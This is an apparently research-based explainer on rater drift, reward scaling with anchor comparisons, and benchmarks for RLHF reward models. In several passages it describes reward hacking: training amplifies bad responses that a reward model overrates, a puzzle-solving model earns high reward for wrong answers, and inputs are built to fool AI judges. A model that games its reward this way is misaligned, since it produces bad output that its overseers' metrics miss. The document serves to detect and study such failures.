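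Agreement rates and accuracy on easy comparisons may both miss a change in raters' preferences. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the more detailed of two good responses in January, but only 40% do in June. Two raters will agree 52% of the time in both months, because 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 whichever response the majority prefers. Accuracy on easy comparisons can also stay at 97%. But a reward model would learn to favour detail from the January answers and to avoid it from the June answers.

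*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that raters who work under the same stressful conditions may all begin to prefer a different kind of response, such as a more emotionally intense one. Hiring more raters under those conditions wouldn't average the shift away. The paper contains no measurements of such a shift, and the hypothesis is difficult to test because preference datasets rarely record workload, breaks or time on task. Developers who want to investigate later would need to save this information now.

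The developer can detect a change in taste only by asking raters about the same contested pairs again. With 200 answers in each month, the fall from 60% to 40% would be about four times the typical error. Giving the pairs both to people who answered in January and to newcomers would show whether the fall came from raters changing their minds or from turnover in the team.

For a single rater, the direction of the changes matters more than their number. If someone answers 100 near-ties twice, about 32 choices may change through ordinary indecision. An even split, with 16 moving towards the longer response and 16 towards the shorter one, is no sign of a new standard. But if 26 move towards the shorter response and six towards the longer one, the rater's standard has probably changed, since chance alone would produce a split that lopsided only about once in 2,000 times.

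Raters' tastes may change for a good reason. They may have learned that long answers often contain padding, in which case their June judgments are the better guide. The developer has to decide whether to keep the new standard, rewrite the instructions or treat the two periods as separate datasets, and easy comparisons don't help with that choice.

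## Fixing the scale of the reward

When raters become less careful, they also change the size of the scores a reward model learns. If 88% of careful raters prefer response A to response B, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward gap of 2. If a less careful pool splits 73–27 on the same pair, the formula gives a gap of 1. A developer can correct for this with anchors, meaning comparisons whose reward gap is already known, and fairly easy comparisons make the best anchors.

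### What comparisons leave undetermined

Only the gap between two scores affects the predicted choice, so the zero point is arbitrary, as Liu, Shi and Sun point out in their review for statisticians. Raters normally compare responses to the same prompt, so a developer could add a different constant to the scores for each prompt without changing the predictions. A score of 3 for a recipe and 2 for a computer program therefore doesn't show that the recipe is the better answer. *ResponseRank* likewise notes that if raters never compare responses across two domains, nothing in the data makes scores from one domain comparable with scores from the other.

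The zero point on leaderboards of AI models is a convention, so only differences between ratings are meaningful. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) describes the standard Elo scale, which multiplies each model's fitted strength by about 174 and adds 1,500. A lead of about 174 points corresponds to a gap of 1 in fitted strength, or a 73% chance of winning a comparison.

The unit of reward is arbitrary too. The basic formula treats all raters as equally noisy. To let them differ, Liu and colleagues, in their work on golden questions, and Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, multiply the gap by the rater's consistency, b:

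p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × gap))

A rater with b = 1 follows the basic formula, and a rater with b = 0 chooses at random. Shejole and colleagues also allow negative values of b, for raters who tend to pick the worse response.

Doubling every gap and halving every rater's b leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, because they depend only on the product of the two. More comparisons of the same kind can't separate them, so researchers usually fix the scale by convention. Shejole and colleagues rescale the rewards so that their typical size is 1, while *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) requires the weights that make up the reward to add up to 1. The basic Bradley-Terry model in effect sets b to 1 for everyone, which makes the noise in the pool's choices the unit of reward.

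These conventions work within one dataset but don't make rewards comparable across datasets. Suppose January's responses come from models of very different quality, and June's come from models half as far apart in quality. Rescaling the rewards in each batch to a typical size of 1 would make June's differences look as large as January's.

### When the unit matters

Whether an unknown unit does harm depends on how the developer uses the reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, consider all the rewards that fit the feedback equally well and calculate the most harm that choosing the wrong one could do in a given use. When the developer uses the reward to pick the best of ten responses to a prompt, a wrong unit does no harm, because the order of the responses is the same in any unit.

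Reinforcement learning is different because it balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose two responses were equally likely before training. With a penalty strength of 0.5, a reward gap of 2 would ideally make the better response 55 times as likely as the other. If careless raters have shrunk the gap to 1, the better response would become only seven times as likely.

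If all the gaps shrink by the same factor, the developer can compensate by weakening the penalty. Uneven shrinkage is harder to fix. If careful raters label the coding comparisons and careless ones label the writing comparisons, the reward model will learn larger gaps for code, and no single penalty strength will suit both. Such a difference could go unnoticed when a developer hires different vendors for different kinds of prompt, as Wang and colleagues did for HelpSteer3.

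### The best anchors are fairly easy

To measure consistency, the developer needs some pairs with known gaps. It can get them by setting b = 1 for January's raters and calculating the gaps from their votes. When June's raters answer the same pairs, the only unknown is their b.

For an anchor with a known gap d, a small change in b shifts b × d by d times as much. One answer carries p(1−p) units of information about b × d, so multiplying by the square of d gives

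information about b = d² × p(1−p)

On a tie, d is zero and the answer carries no information about b, because raters split evenly however consistent they are. As with a single-feature reward, the information is greatest when b × d is about 2.4, where about 92% of answers favour the same response. The last column of the table gives the number of answers needed to estimate b with a standard error of 10%.

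| Answers that favour the better response | b × gap | Information compared with the best anchor | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0% | No number is enough |
| 60% | 0.4 | 9% | 2,534 |
| 75% | 1.1 | 52% | 442 |
| 92% | 2.4 | 100% | 228 |
| 95% | 2.9 | 94% | 243 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 48% | 478 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 11% | 2,098 |

Anchor pairs with 90% to 95% agreement work almost equally well. A pair with 99% agreement is still about half as informative as the best anchor, but its gap is hard to estimate precisely. If 99 of 100 raters pick the same response, the estimated gap is 4.6, and one more dissenter would lower it to 3.9. If 92 of 100 do, one more dissenter would lower it only from 2.4 to 2.3.

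Suppose January's raters split 92–8 on the anchors and June's split 85–15. June's split gives a product b × d of 1.73, compared with 2.44 in January, so b has fallen to 0.71. The developer should then divide all of June's gaps by 0.71. A new pair that splits June's raters 75–25 has an apparent gap of 1.1, which becomes about 1.55 on January's scale. January's raters would have split about 82–18 on it.

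With 230 anchor answers in each month, the standard error of that 0.71 is about 0.10. The developer can be confident that consistency has fallen, but can't tell whether it has fallen by a tenth or by half. With 1,000 answers in each month, the standard error would be about 0.05. As with gold questions, the answers should cover many pairs, and the developer shouldn't use the same votes to select the anchors and to measure their gaps.

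Few developers can collect hundreds of anchor answers from every rater. *PEBS* (2026), which deals with raters who use a 0–100 scale differently, mentions the classical remedy of partial pooling. Partial pooling pulls each rater's estimate towards the group average, more strongly for raters who have given few answers. A rater with 20 anchor answers then gets a value of b close to the average, unless those answers are very unusual.

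Random guessing also lowers scores on the anchors, but unlike a low b, it keeps them well below 100% even when the gap is large. Suppose one rater has b = 0.5 and never guesses, while another has b = 1 and guesses on 36% of comparisons. Both will pick the better response 77% of the time when the gap is 2.4. When the gap is 6, the first will pick it 95% of the time and the second only 82%. A developer who wants to know which problem the raters have should therefore include some nearly unanimous pairs along with the 92% ones.

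### Chains of near-ties

A developer who collects only near-ties can still estimate a large gap by adding up small ones, though the errors add up as well. For example, if A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 1, then A should beat C by 2.

Suppose the true gap between two responses is 4, so that 98% of raters prefer the better one. The developer has N comparisons to spend and can either ask about the pair directly or go through responses of intermediate quality. With k steps, each step covers a gap of 4/k and gets N/k comparisons. The variance of one step is k / (N × p(1−p)), where p is the share of raters who agree on that step. Adding up k steps gives

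variance = k² / (N × p(1−p))

| Steps | Gap per step | Raters who agree on each step | Variance of the total | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 98% | 57/N | 1,415 |
| 2 | 2 | 88% | 38/N | 952 |
| 4 | 1 | 73% | 81/N | 2,034 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 62% | 272/N | 6,808 |

At a dollar per answer, the chain of eight near-ties costs about $6,800, while two fairly easy steps give the same precision for about $950. Even the direct comparison, which looked wasteful when judged by p(1−p) alone, costs about a fifth as much as the eight-step chain. The best gap per step is again about 2.4, because the chain's variance depends on the same product of the squared gap and p(1−p).

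Very large gaps need to be measured as a chain of smaller ones. Measuring a gap of 12 directly would take about 4 million comparisons, because almost every answer would be the same. Measuring it in five steps of 2.4 would take about 8,200 comparisons in total for the same precision.

Chaining also relies on gaps adding up. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that they generally don't when raters pay more attention to some pairs than to others. If the steps from A to B and from B to C each look like 1, but a direct comparison of A and C gives 3, no set of scores can fit all three results. A few direct comparisons across the chain would reveal such a mismatch, and these will often be easy.

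An anchor won't resolve every ambiguity in comparisons. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* also considers default preferences, such as a liking for concise answers regardless of content. The Bradley-Terry model can fit such a preference perfectly by including it in the reward. Without further assumptions, many combinations of reward, attention and default preferences explain the same choices.

### When one response always wins

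If everyone agrees on an anchor comparison, the answers don't determine the size of the gap. Glickman (2026), in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players*, gives the example of a player who beats another five times in a row. These results are most probable if the winner's chance of winning each game is 100%, which corresponds to an infinite gap. Any finite gap fits slightly worse than a larger one.

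In 1957 the mathematician Lester Ford published the condition that rules this out. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) states that, however the items are divided into two groups, some item in the first group must have beaten some item in the second. This must also hold when the groups are swapped, so each group needs at least one win against the other. A response that never loses breaks the condition, and so does a group of responses that always beats the rest.

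Unanimous answers give only a lower bound on the reward gap between two responses. With 95% confidence, the gap is at least 1.8 after twenty unanimous answers, 3.5 after a hundred and 5.8 after a thousand. The true gap could still be 6 or 60, so the pair can't be used to fix the scale of the reward.

Statisticians get a finite answer by adding a penalty or some invented results. One of the methods Glickman describes credits both sides of each pair with a small extra number of wins, δ. The analyst can choose δ by asking how likely a second win would be after a single observed one. The answer, q, gives

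δ = (1 − q) / (2q − 1)

For the five straight wins, q = 99% gives a gap of 6.2, q = 90% a gap of 3.7, and q = 67% a gap of 1.8. The five wins are the same in all three cases, so the analyst's assumption largely determines the estimate.

Another method is to invent a "phantom player" of fixed strength and give every real player a fractional win and a fractional loss against it. This also fixes the zero point, because all scores are relative to the phantom. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) similarly gives each player one fictitious win and one fictitious loss. These methods keep the estimates finite, but comparisons with a phantom don't show whether real raters have become noisier.

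If every response had a separate score, most preference datasets would fail Ford's condition, because raters often see only two responses to a prompt. A reward model avoids this by computing scores from features that many responses share. But if responses with a particular feature win every time, training can keep improving the fit by increasing that feature's weight. Developers can limit this by penalising large weights or stopping the training early. DPO has a related problem with unanimous pairs.

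Lopsided results also cause trouble on leaderboards that compare every model with one fixed opponent. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tried each of 22 models as the fixed opponent on 750 prompts, with AI models as judges. OpenAI's o3, the strongest, beat every other model on about 500 of the prompts, so those prompts didn't help rank the others. With o3 as the opponent, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.82 with one based on all possible pairings, where 1 is a perfect match. With Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model, the correlation was 0.96.

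Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend a mediocre opponent for ranking models, so their advice doesn't directly apply to measuring how consistent raters are. Near-ties can be useful for ranking, but a developer can't learn anything about b from them. Still, an opponent that always wins is a poor choice for both purposes.

### Anchors in other fields

Researchers who test sound quality include anchors in their standard procedures. The International Telecommunication Union recommends a test in which listeners rate several versions of a short recording from 0 to 100. Its *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015) requires three of the versions to be controls: an unlabelled copy of the original and two muffled copies, one without the frequencies above 3.5 kHz and one without those above 7 kHz.

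The stated reason is that suitable anchors keep listeners' use of the rating scale stable. Without them, listeners who heard only good recordings might use the whole range and give a small flaw a very low score. Anchors also help researchers combine results from different laboratories, because all the listeners have rated some of the same kinds of damage.

ITU uses the same items to screen listeners. It excludes people who rate the hidden original below 90 on more than 15% of recordings, or who rate the 7 kHz version above 90 that often. But if more than a quarter of listeners rate the 7 kHz version of a recording above 90, the muffling may have been hard to hear, and nobody should be excluded because of that recording. ITU also warns that anchors can influence the results, and says they should have flaws similar to those of the systems being tested. For AI responses, a subtly incomplete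 answer may therefore be a better anchor than a string of random words.

In machine translation, researchers hide deliberately damaged translations among the real ones to find raters who don't notice the damage. Ji and colleagues used similar checks and adjusted the damage to the length of the question, replacing one word in a question of up to three words, four in a question of nine to 15, and about a fifth of the words in the longest questions.

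A developer could adapt the idea to make anchors. Deleting one useful sentence from a response might lead 75% of raters to prefer the original, and deleting two might raise that to 92%. The developer would have to measure the actual splits by asking people to compare the pairs.

Exam designers put different versions of a test on one scale by including some of the same questions, called anchors, in each version. Suppose candidates average 70% on the spring version and 62% on the autumn version. The autumn questions may have been harder, or the candidates weaker. If the autumn group is also eight points behind on the anchors, the candidates were weaker. Similarly, a fixed set of easy comparisons helps to show whether the other pairs are harder or the raters are worse.

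### Linking batches of preference data

A developer could include the same set of 92% pairs in every batch, use them to estimate each batch's consistency, and rescale the gaps accordingly. This doesn't seem to have been documented for any preference dataset, though companies may do it privately. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, a post about the code behind a well-known leaderboard based on human votes, describes a Bradley-Terry model with adjustments for writing style and for models with few votes, but doesn't mention fixed anchors or a procedure for linking batches.

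The closest documented example uses games instead of human preferences. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes Game Arena, where Google DeepMind and Kaggle have AI models play each other at chess, poker and eight other games. When new models join, the researchers hold fixed the average rating of a group of unchanged older models, so that newcomers don't shift the reference level.

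Holding the older models' average fixed sets the zero point of the scale but not its unit. That may be enough for games like chess, where the rules decide who wins and the judging doesn't get noisier over time. On a leaderboard based on human votes, a noisier group of voters would shrink the gaps between all the models, including the older ones, and the fixed average wouldn't reveal it. To detect the change, the developer would have to collect new votes on the same responses and check whether the gaps between the older models had shrunk.

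Game Arena also shows how efficient scheduling can reduce the data available for this purpose. Its software requests fewer matches between two models once the probability that one is better exceeds 95%, which saved about 62% of matches. This works well for a ranking, but lopsided pairings reach the threshold soonest, so the estimated sizes of large gaps will depend more on chains of closer pairings. A developer who adopts a similar rule for human comparisons should exempt the anchors from it.

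Anchors can also be labels on single responses. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) label responses by whether they exceed a low and a high threshold of quality. They want to separate a response's average reward from the spread of opinion about it, which the basic Bradley-Terry model can't do. When raters disagree because their tastes differ, that model can only shrink the gap between the two rewards, as if the responses were similar in quality.

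Multiplying all the averages and standard deviations in the model by the same number leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The thresholds remove this ambiguity, because how often a response exceeds each one determines its average reward and standard deviation. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If a response exceeds the low one 84% of the time and the high one 16% of the time, its average reward is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. If the figures are 98% and 84%, the average is 3 and the standard deviation is 2.

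Fang and colleagues report better results than other methods on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. However, their threshold labels came from existing reward models and AI judges, so the scale depends on how those systems score responses. To tie the scale to human judgement, a developer would have to ask people whether each response is good enough, and they could become stricter or more lenient over time.

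## Testing reward models on obvious cases

Easy comparisons can test the reward model as well as the raters. The developer has the model score both responses in each pair, then counts how often the better one gets the higher score. People need to label the pairs only once, and the developer can run the test again on every later version of the model.

Mistakes on hard pairs are difficult to interpret. Suppose each pair is labelled by one rater, and raters agree with the majority only 65% of the time. Even a reward model that always scored the majority's choice higher would match only 65% of the labels, so a model that matches 63% is hard to fault. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues noted in *RewardBench* (2024) that disagreement between raters limits accuracy to 60–70% on older test sets such as OpenAI's summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness data.

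When a reward model disagrees with the label on an obvious pair, the model is much more likely to be wrong than when it disagrees on a hard pair. If people pick the expected response 99% of the time and the model scores it higher 93% of the time, the model makes seven times as many mistakes as people do. A model as accurate as people would get seven or more of 100 pairs wrong in only about one test in 14,000. The developer can also read the seven pairs in a few minutes and check whether the labels are wrong. The developer would learn much less from reading the 37 misses on 100 hard pairs, because either response is defensible in many of them.

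### RewardBench

RewardBench was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. It contains 2,985 pairs in four sections: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. The 358 Chat pairs are mostly easy. In one subset, each pair has an answer from GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, and one from Alpaca 7B, a small early chatbot. In another, each pair has a response rated 10 and a response rated 1. The 456 Chat Hard pairs are subtler, and in many of them the worse response is well written but answers a slightly different prompt.

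The easy section, Chat, exposed defects that did not show up in the harder ones. On Chat Hard, Qwen1.5-7B-Chat scored 69.1% and FsfairX, a reward model based on Llama 3, scored 65.1%. Qwen also led on Reasoning, by 90.4% to 86.4%. Anyone who looked only at these two sections would have chosen Qwen. But FsfairX got all but two of the 358 Chat pairs right, while Qwen got 53.6% right, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. A smaller Qwen model scored 38.8%.

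What counts as obvious also depends on the subject. UltraRM-13B scored 96.4% on Chat, but when one response complied with a dangerous request and the other refused, it scored the refusal higher in only 18 of 100 pairs. Easy pairs about cooking and travel would not have revealed this problem. Lambert and colleagues suggest that a model trained for helpfulness without much safety data will score refusals this way.

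A reward model's score on the easy section, Chat, predicts little about its score on the hard one, Chat Hard. Among the 20 open models with the best overall scores in 2024, the correlation between the two is about 0.07. Selecting models by overall score lowers that correlation, but individual models also show large gaps between easy and hard cases. Starling-RM-34B, for example, scored 96.9% on Chat but only 31.3% on one of the adversarial subsets of Chat Hard.

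Most models now score too close to 100% on the Chat section for it to distinguish between them. Many already scored 95–100% on its easiest subset in 2024. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports that a general-purpose language model with only 4 billion parameters, used as a judge, scored 93.5% on Chat but 61.4% on Chat Hard.

### RM-Bench

Pairing a strong model's response with a weak model's makes the better one easy to recognise, but a reward model may recognise it by the strong model's style. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses GPT-4o to write most of the responses, both correct and incorrect. Each of the 1,327 prompts has one correct and one incorrect answer, and each answer comes in three versions: a short one, a longer one in plain text, and a longer one with headings and lists.

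Matching every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine pairs per prompt, which fall into three conditions. The correct answer is more elaborate in the easy condition, both answers have the same style in the normal condition, and the incorrect answer is more elaborate in the hard condition.

These labels don't mean that people would find the pairs easy. In one example, the correct answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the incorrect one differs only in replacing "superposition" with "entanglement". A rater who knows no physics would have to guess in any condition. One reward model scored the correct answer 4.48, the incorrect one 4.47, and a longer incorrect answer 4.66.

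The table compares four models from 2024 with a simple rule that ignores the content.

| | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pick the more elaborate response | 100% | about 50% | 0% |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

Skywork had the best average of nearly 40 models, yet did worse than chance in the hard condition. BTRM-Qwen2-7B had the best easy score among the top 20 and the second-worst hard score. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) points out that a reward model that relies on length or formatting will pass the easy condition and fail the hard one. Passing the easy condition can therefore result from a flaw that causes errors on other comparisons.

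SOLAR has the opposite problem. It did best in the hard condition and worst in the easy one, which suggests that it favours plain, short responses even when they are wrong. A developer who tested it only on the hard pairs would mistake this preference for good judgement.

*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) finds a milder version of this in models that, like Nemotron, score several qualities separately and add up the scores. Such a model may deduct points for length, and on easy pairs the deduction can outweigh the higher score for correctness. These models did relatively badly on the easy and normal pairs, although their scores on the hard pairs were respectable.

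### RewardBench 2 and newer tests

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the successor to RewardBench, has harder questions. It contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions that people had put to chatbots. For most prompts, a reward model has to score one correct response higher than three incorrect ones, so guessing scores 25%, compared with 50% on the original. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than they did on the original.

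Two of the six subsets were still nearly saturated when the benchmark came out. The top model, a newer Skywork model with 8 billion parameters, scored 98.4% on Focus and 96.7% on Safety, compared with 66.3% on following precise instructions, such as ending every sentence with an emoji.

Focus comes closest to testing obvious cases, because its wrong responses answer a different question. For example, one prompt asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, but the wrong responses discuss the effects of the bombings on international relations, the environment and public opinion.

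General-purpose models did worse on Focus than specialised reward models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge, scored 80.5%, although it had the best mathematics score of the leading models, 89.8%. Some of its errors on Focus may come from faulty questions, because Malik and colleagues checked their method of producing the off-topic responses but not every response. Skywork's score of 98.4% suggests that faulty questions explain few of those errors.

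The Ties subset tests the size of reward gaps as well as their direction. Each of its 102 prompts, such as "Name a color of the rainbow," has several equally good answers. A reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between correct and incorrect answers should be larger than the differences among the correct ones.

Suppose a reward model gives "red" 5.0, "green" 4.2 and "brown" 3.9. The order is right, but the gap between the two correct answers is 0.8, and the gap between "green" and the incorrect "brown" is only 0.3. Reinforcement learning with this reward would do more to make the language model answer "red" every time than to stop it from answering "brown". The best score on Ties was 90.6%. A Skywork model with 4 billion parameters scored 96.6% on Focus but only 67.4% on Ties. It could nearly always identify an off-topic response, but it often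 got the sizes of the gaps wrong.

Researchers have largely switched to harder tests. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) uses five benchmarks, including RewardBench 2 but not the original RewardBench. Other new benchmarks cover specific uses. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual tastes, *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) covers long research reports, and *OSReward* (2026) has 27 AI judges decide whether a computer-use agent completed its task.

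### Using a saturated test to catch regressions

A test that every good model passes can show when a new version has broken, though not which model is best. Software engineers call such a test a regression test.

Suppose a reward model normally gets 1% of obvious pairs wrong, and a bug in retraining raises that to 5%. On 358 pairs, the size of the Chat section, the expected number of mistakes rises from about 4 to about 18. If the developer investigates whenever there are ten or more mistakes, they will catch the bug about 98% of the time and have a false alarm less than once in 200 retrainings. To detect a drop in accuracy from 65% to 61% on hard pairs as reliably, they would need about 3,200 pairs.

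Malik and colleagues needed about eight minutes to run all of RewardBench 2 on a typical reward model with 8 billion parameters. A developer can rerun the test after every change to the training data or the code, and look at each pair that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.

However, public test pairs can leak into the training data. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that the makers of one leading reward model found 4,957 training pairs that overlapped with prompts in RewardBench and removed them from the next version. A model trained on leaked pairs may pass the regression test because it has memorized the answers, so developers also need some obvious pairs that they have never published.

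### When the wording changes

Rewording a benchmark is one way to check whether a reward model has learned more than the benchmark itself. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) alters the RewardBench pairs in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. In one example, the prompt "Name two animal species that live in the ocean" becomes "Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea", and the answer "Dolphin and shark" becomes "Shark and dolphin".

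They trained a reward model on HelpSteer2 in the ordinary way and compared its accuracy on the original and altered pairs.

| RewardBench section | Original pairs | Altered pairs | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 15.3 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 16.6 |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 9.2 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 20.7 |

On Chat, the share of mistakes more than tripled, from 6.4% to 21.7%. These averages include some changes meant to mislead the model, and paraphrasing alone lowered this model's Chat score by only 5 points. It lowered leading reward models' scores more, by between 8 and 16 points across the sections where the researchers used it. Very small edits often did no harm. Adding quotation marks or extra spaces around punctuation lowered the leading models' scores by at most 2 points.

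Faulty paraphrases may account for part of the loss from paraphrasing. A language model wrote them, and Wu and colleagues checked only a small sample by hand, so some may have changed the meaning.

The mathematics pairs provide cleaner evidence. In RewardBench, every correct solution puts its final answer in a box, while every incorrect one puts it under the heading "Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the accuracy of one Skywork model fell from 95% to 73%, apparently because it had been getting some of the pairs right by relying on the box. Another leading model lost no accuracy.

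The alterations also changed the ranking of models. Of the seven reward models that give numerical scores, the one with the highest original accuracy was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 alterations.

Wu and colleagues found that reward models' accuracy could fall far below chance on inputs built to mislead them. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that AI judges sometimes accept responses that contain no real answer. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), two reward models scored 39% and 43% on Korean responses with false information that native speakers would easily spot, while two AI judges scored 67% and 69%. The reward model that scored 39% was a version of FsfairX, which had missed only two of the 358 Chat pairs in English.

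### Why training finds the mistakes

A mistake that a reward model rarely makes hardly affects its benchmark score, but reinforcement learning can make that mistake common. Reinforcement learning moves the language model towards responses unlike those that raters compared. If the reward model overrates some plainly bad kind of response, the language model will produce more of it.

Suppose the starting model writes one such response in every 1,000, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 4 points above a good response. With a penalty strength of 0.5, as in the earlier example, ideal training multiplies the odds of the bad response by e⁸, or about 3,000. Such responses would then make up about three-quarters of the language model's output. A test of 3,000 ordinary pairs would contain only a handful of them, and getting them all wrong would lower the reward model's accuracy by a fraction of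 a percentage point.

The risk also grows when the developer generates many responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. If one response in 1,000 is of the bad kind, the chance of getting at least one is 6% with 64 responses and 63% with 1,000. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a reward model that scored a long, step-by-step wrong answer above a short correct one, and notes that this danger grows as more elaborate responses become available.

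*(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024) shows an extreme case with arithmetic puzzles. In one puzzle, the language model had to combine 3, 3, 7 and 6 to make 24. It reached 22, but the reward model still gave the answer a score of 3.3. With the usual safeguards switched off, including the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the language model received many high rewards for wrong answers during training while its true performance fell to zero. Testing the reward model on a few pairs of correct and obviously wrong answers would have revealed the defect before training.

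With large language models, the damage is usually less dramatic. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained the same language model with reward models of different sizes. With the smallest reward model (7 billion parameters), the language model increased its reward partly by writing longer responses. With the largest (72 billion), response lengths were much more stable and the results were better.

A fixed set of obvious pairs can miss such problems, because nobody knows in advance which strange responses will emerge in training. The developer can add new pairs during training. People read the responses that currently earn the highest rewards and pair any plainly bad ones with ordinary good answers. If the reward model scores the bad response higher, the developer has found a mistake that is already reinforcing bad responses in training.

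### Benchmark scores and results after training

Developers want to use benchmark scores to pick the reward model that will produce the best language model. The scores are a fairly good guide when the language model stays fixed and the reward model only picks among its responses. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses to questions in mathematics, coding and other subjects. The models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their choices.

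The Factuality subset predicted the results best, while Focus and Ties predicted them less well. Malik and colleagues point out that none of the tasks directly measured the skills that Focus and Ties test. A reward model's ability to spot an off-topic answer is a poor predictor of its ability to pick the correct solution to an equation.

The link largely broke down in reinforcement learning with 17 reward models. Before training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The table shows the reward models' accuracy on the original RewardBench alongside the language model's scores after training.

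| Reward models | RewardBench accuracy | Language model after training |
|---|---|---|
| Nine that matched the language model and its training prompts | 76–86% | 59.5–60.7 |
| Five that came from a different model or had other training prompts | 87–89% | 54.5–58.5 |
| Three that learned from reversed labels | 68%, 54% and 22% | 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0 |

The five reward models with the highest accuracy produced worse language models than any of the nine in the first row. Without the three spoiled models, the correlation between accuracy and the final result is about −0.8. The most accurate models happened to be the ones that didn't match the language model. Malik and colleagues identify that mismatch as the cause, so the correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful.

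The bottom row is the best argument for a sanity test. The reward model with 22% accuracy lowered the language model's score from 54.1 to 38.0, and the one with 54% accuracy brought no real improvement. Even a short test would have flagged both. Among the nine reward models in the first row, a ten-point difference in accuracy had no visible effect on the result.

*RM-Bench* also finds a weak link between benchmark scores and results after training. It reports a correlation of 0.55 for its own scores and 0.21 for RewardBench scores. Both figures come from only four reward models, and neither is statistically significant. *RM-Bench* also used accuracy in its normal or hard condition for this comparison, so the result is not evidence in favour of easy pairs.

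*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) reports a larger experiment with 17 reward models. Accuracy on a multilingual version of RewardBench explained less than 10% of the variation in results after training, while accuracy on the paper's own benchmark explained more than 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* likewise reports that its benchmark predicts results better than others do. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) describes the newer benchmarks as a response to doubts about the old ones. But researchers tend to test a new benchmark on tasks close to its own subject, which makes it likely to predict results better than the benchmarks it is compared with.

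One reason for the weak correlations is that good reward models have similar scores. In *R-Align* (2026), accuracy on HelpSteer3 ranged only from 73% to 76%, and its correlation with results after training was 0.37. A score that also considered whether the models gave sound reasons for their choices had a correlation of 0.95. On an easy subset where good models score between 97% and 100%, accuracy is even less able to predict those results.

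Accuracy also counts every mistake equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some wrong rankings are harmless in training and a few help. Measures that give more weight to harmful mistakes usually predicted results better than accuracy, although the correlation was sometimes still weak.

Wu and colleagues found that a less accurate reward model could give better results. They trained a second model to give paraphrases similar scores, which reduced the drop in accuracy on altered Chat pairs from 15.3 points to 7.9. The second model was less accurate than the first on the original pairs in all four sections of RewardBench. But when each model picked the best of 64 responses, an AI judge preferred the second model's choices more often, in up to 59% of cases. The advantage remained when the two choices were almost equally long.

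## What easy pairs do when models are trained on them

Several experiments have found that language models learn more from pairs with a clear winner than from close calls, even though each answer to an easy comparison adds little information about the reward gap. Others have found the reverse. Most of these experiments used labels from AI judges or reward models, and nobody checked whether 95% of people would agree, so "easy" usually means that a model rates the pair as clear-cut.

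### Experiments that favour easy pairs

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measured how hard each pair is for a language model to learn. They split a preference dataset in half, trained a model on one half with DPO, and calculated the loss on each pair in the other half. A high loss means the model still ranks the two responses wrongly, or barely correctly, after training on similar data. They repeated this with three random splits and averaged the losses.

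In one experiment, four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters did better when trained on only the easiest 50% of UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4, than on the whole dataset. The same was true of the easiest 60% of Argilla 7K, a smaller, cleaner dataset. Removing the hard pairs mattered more than the order in which the models saw the rest.

The table shows results on AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo.

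| Training on UltraFeedback | Mistral 7B, win rate | Llama 3 8B, win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 6.2% | 4.6% |
| DPO on all pairs | 12.5% | 15.5% |
| DPO on the easiest half | 28.9% | 25.3% |

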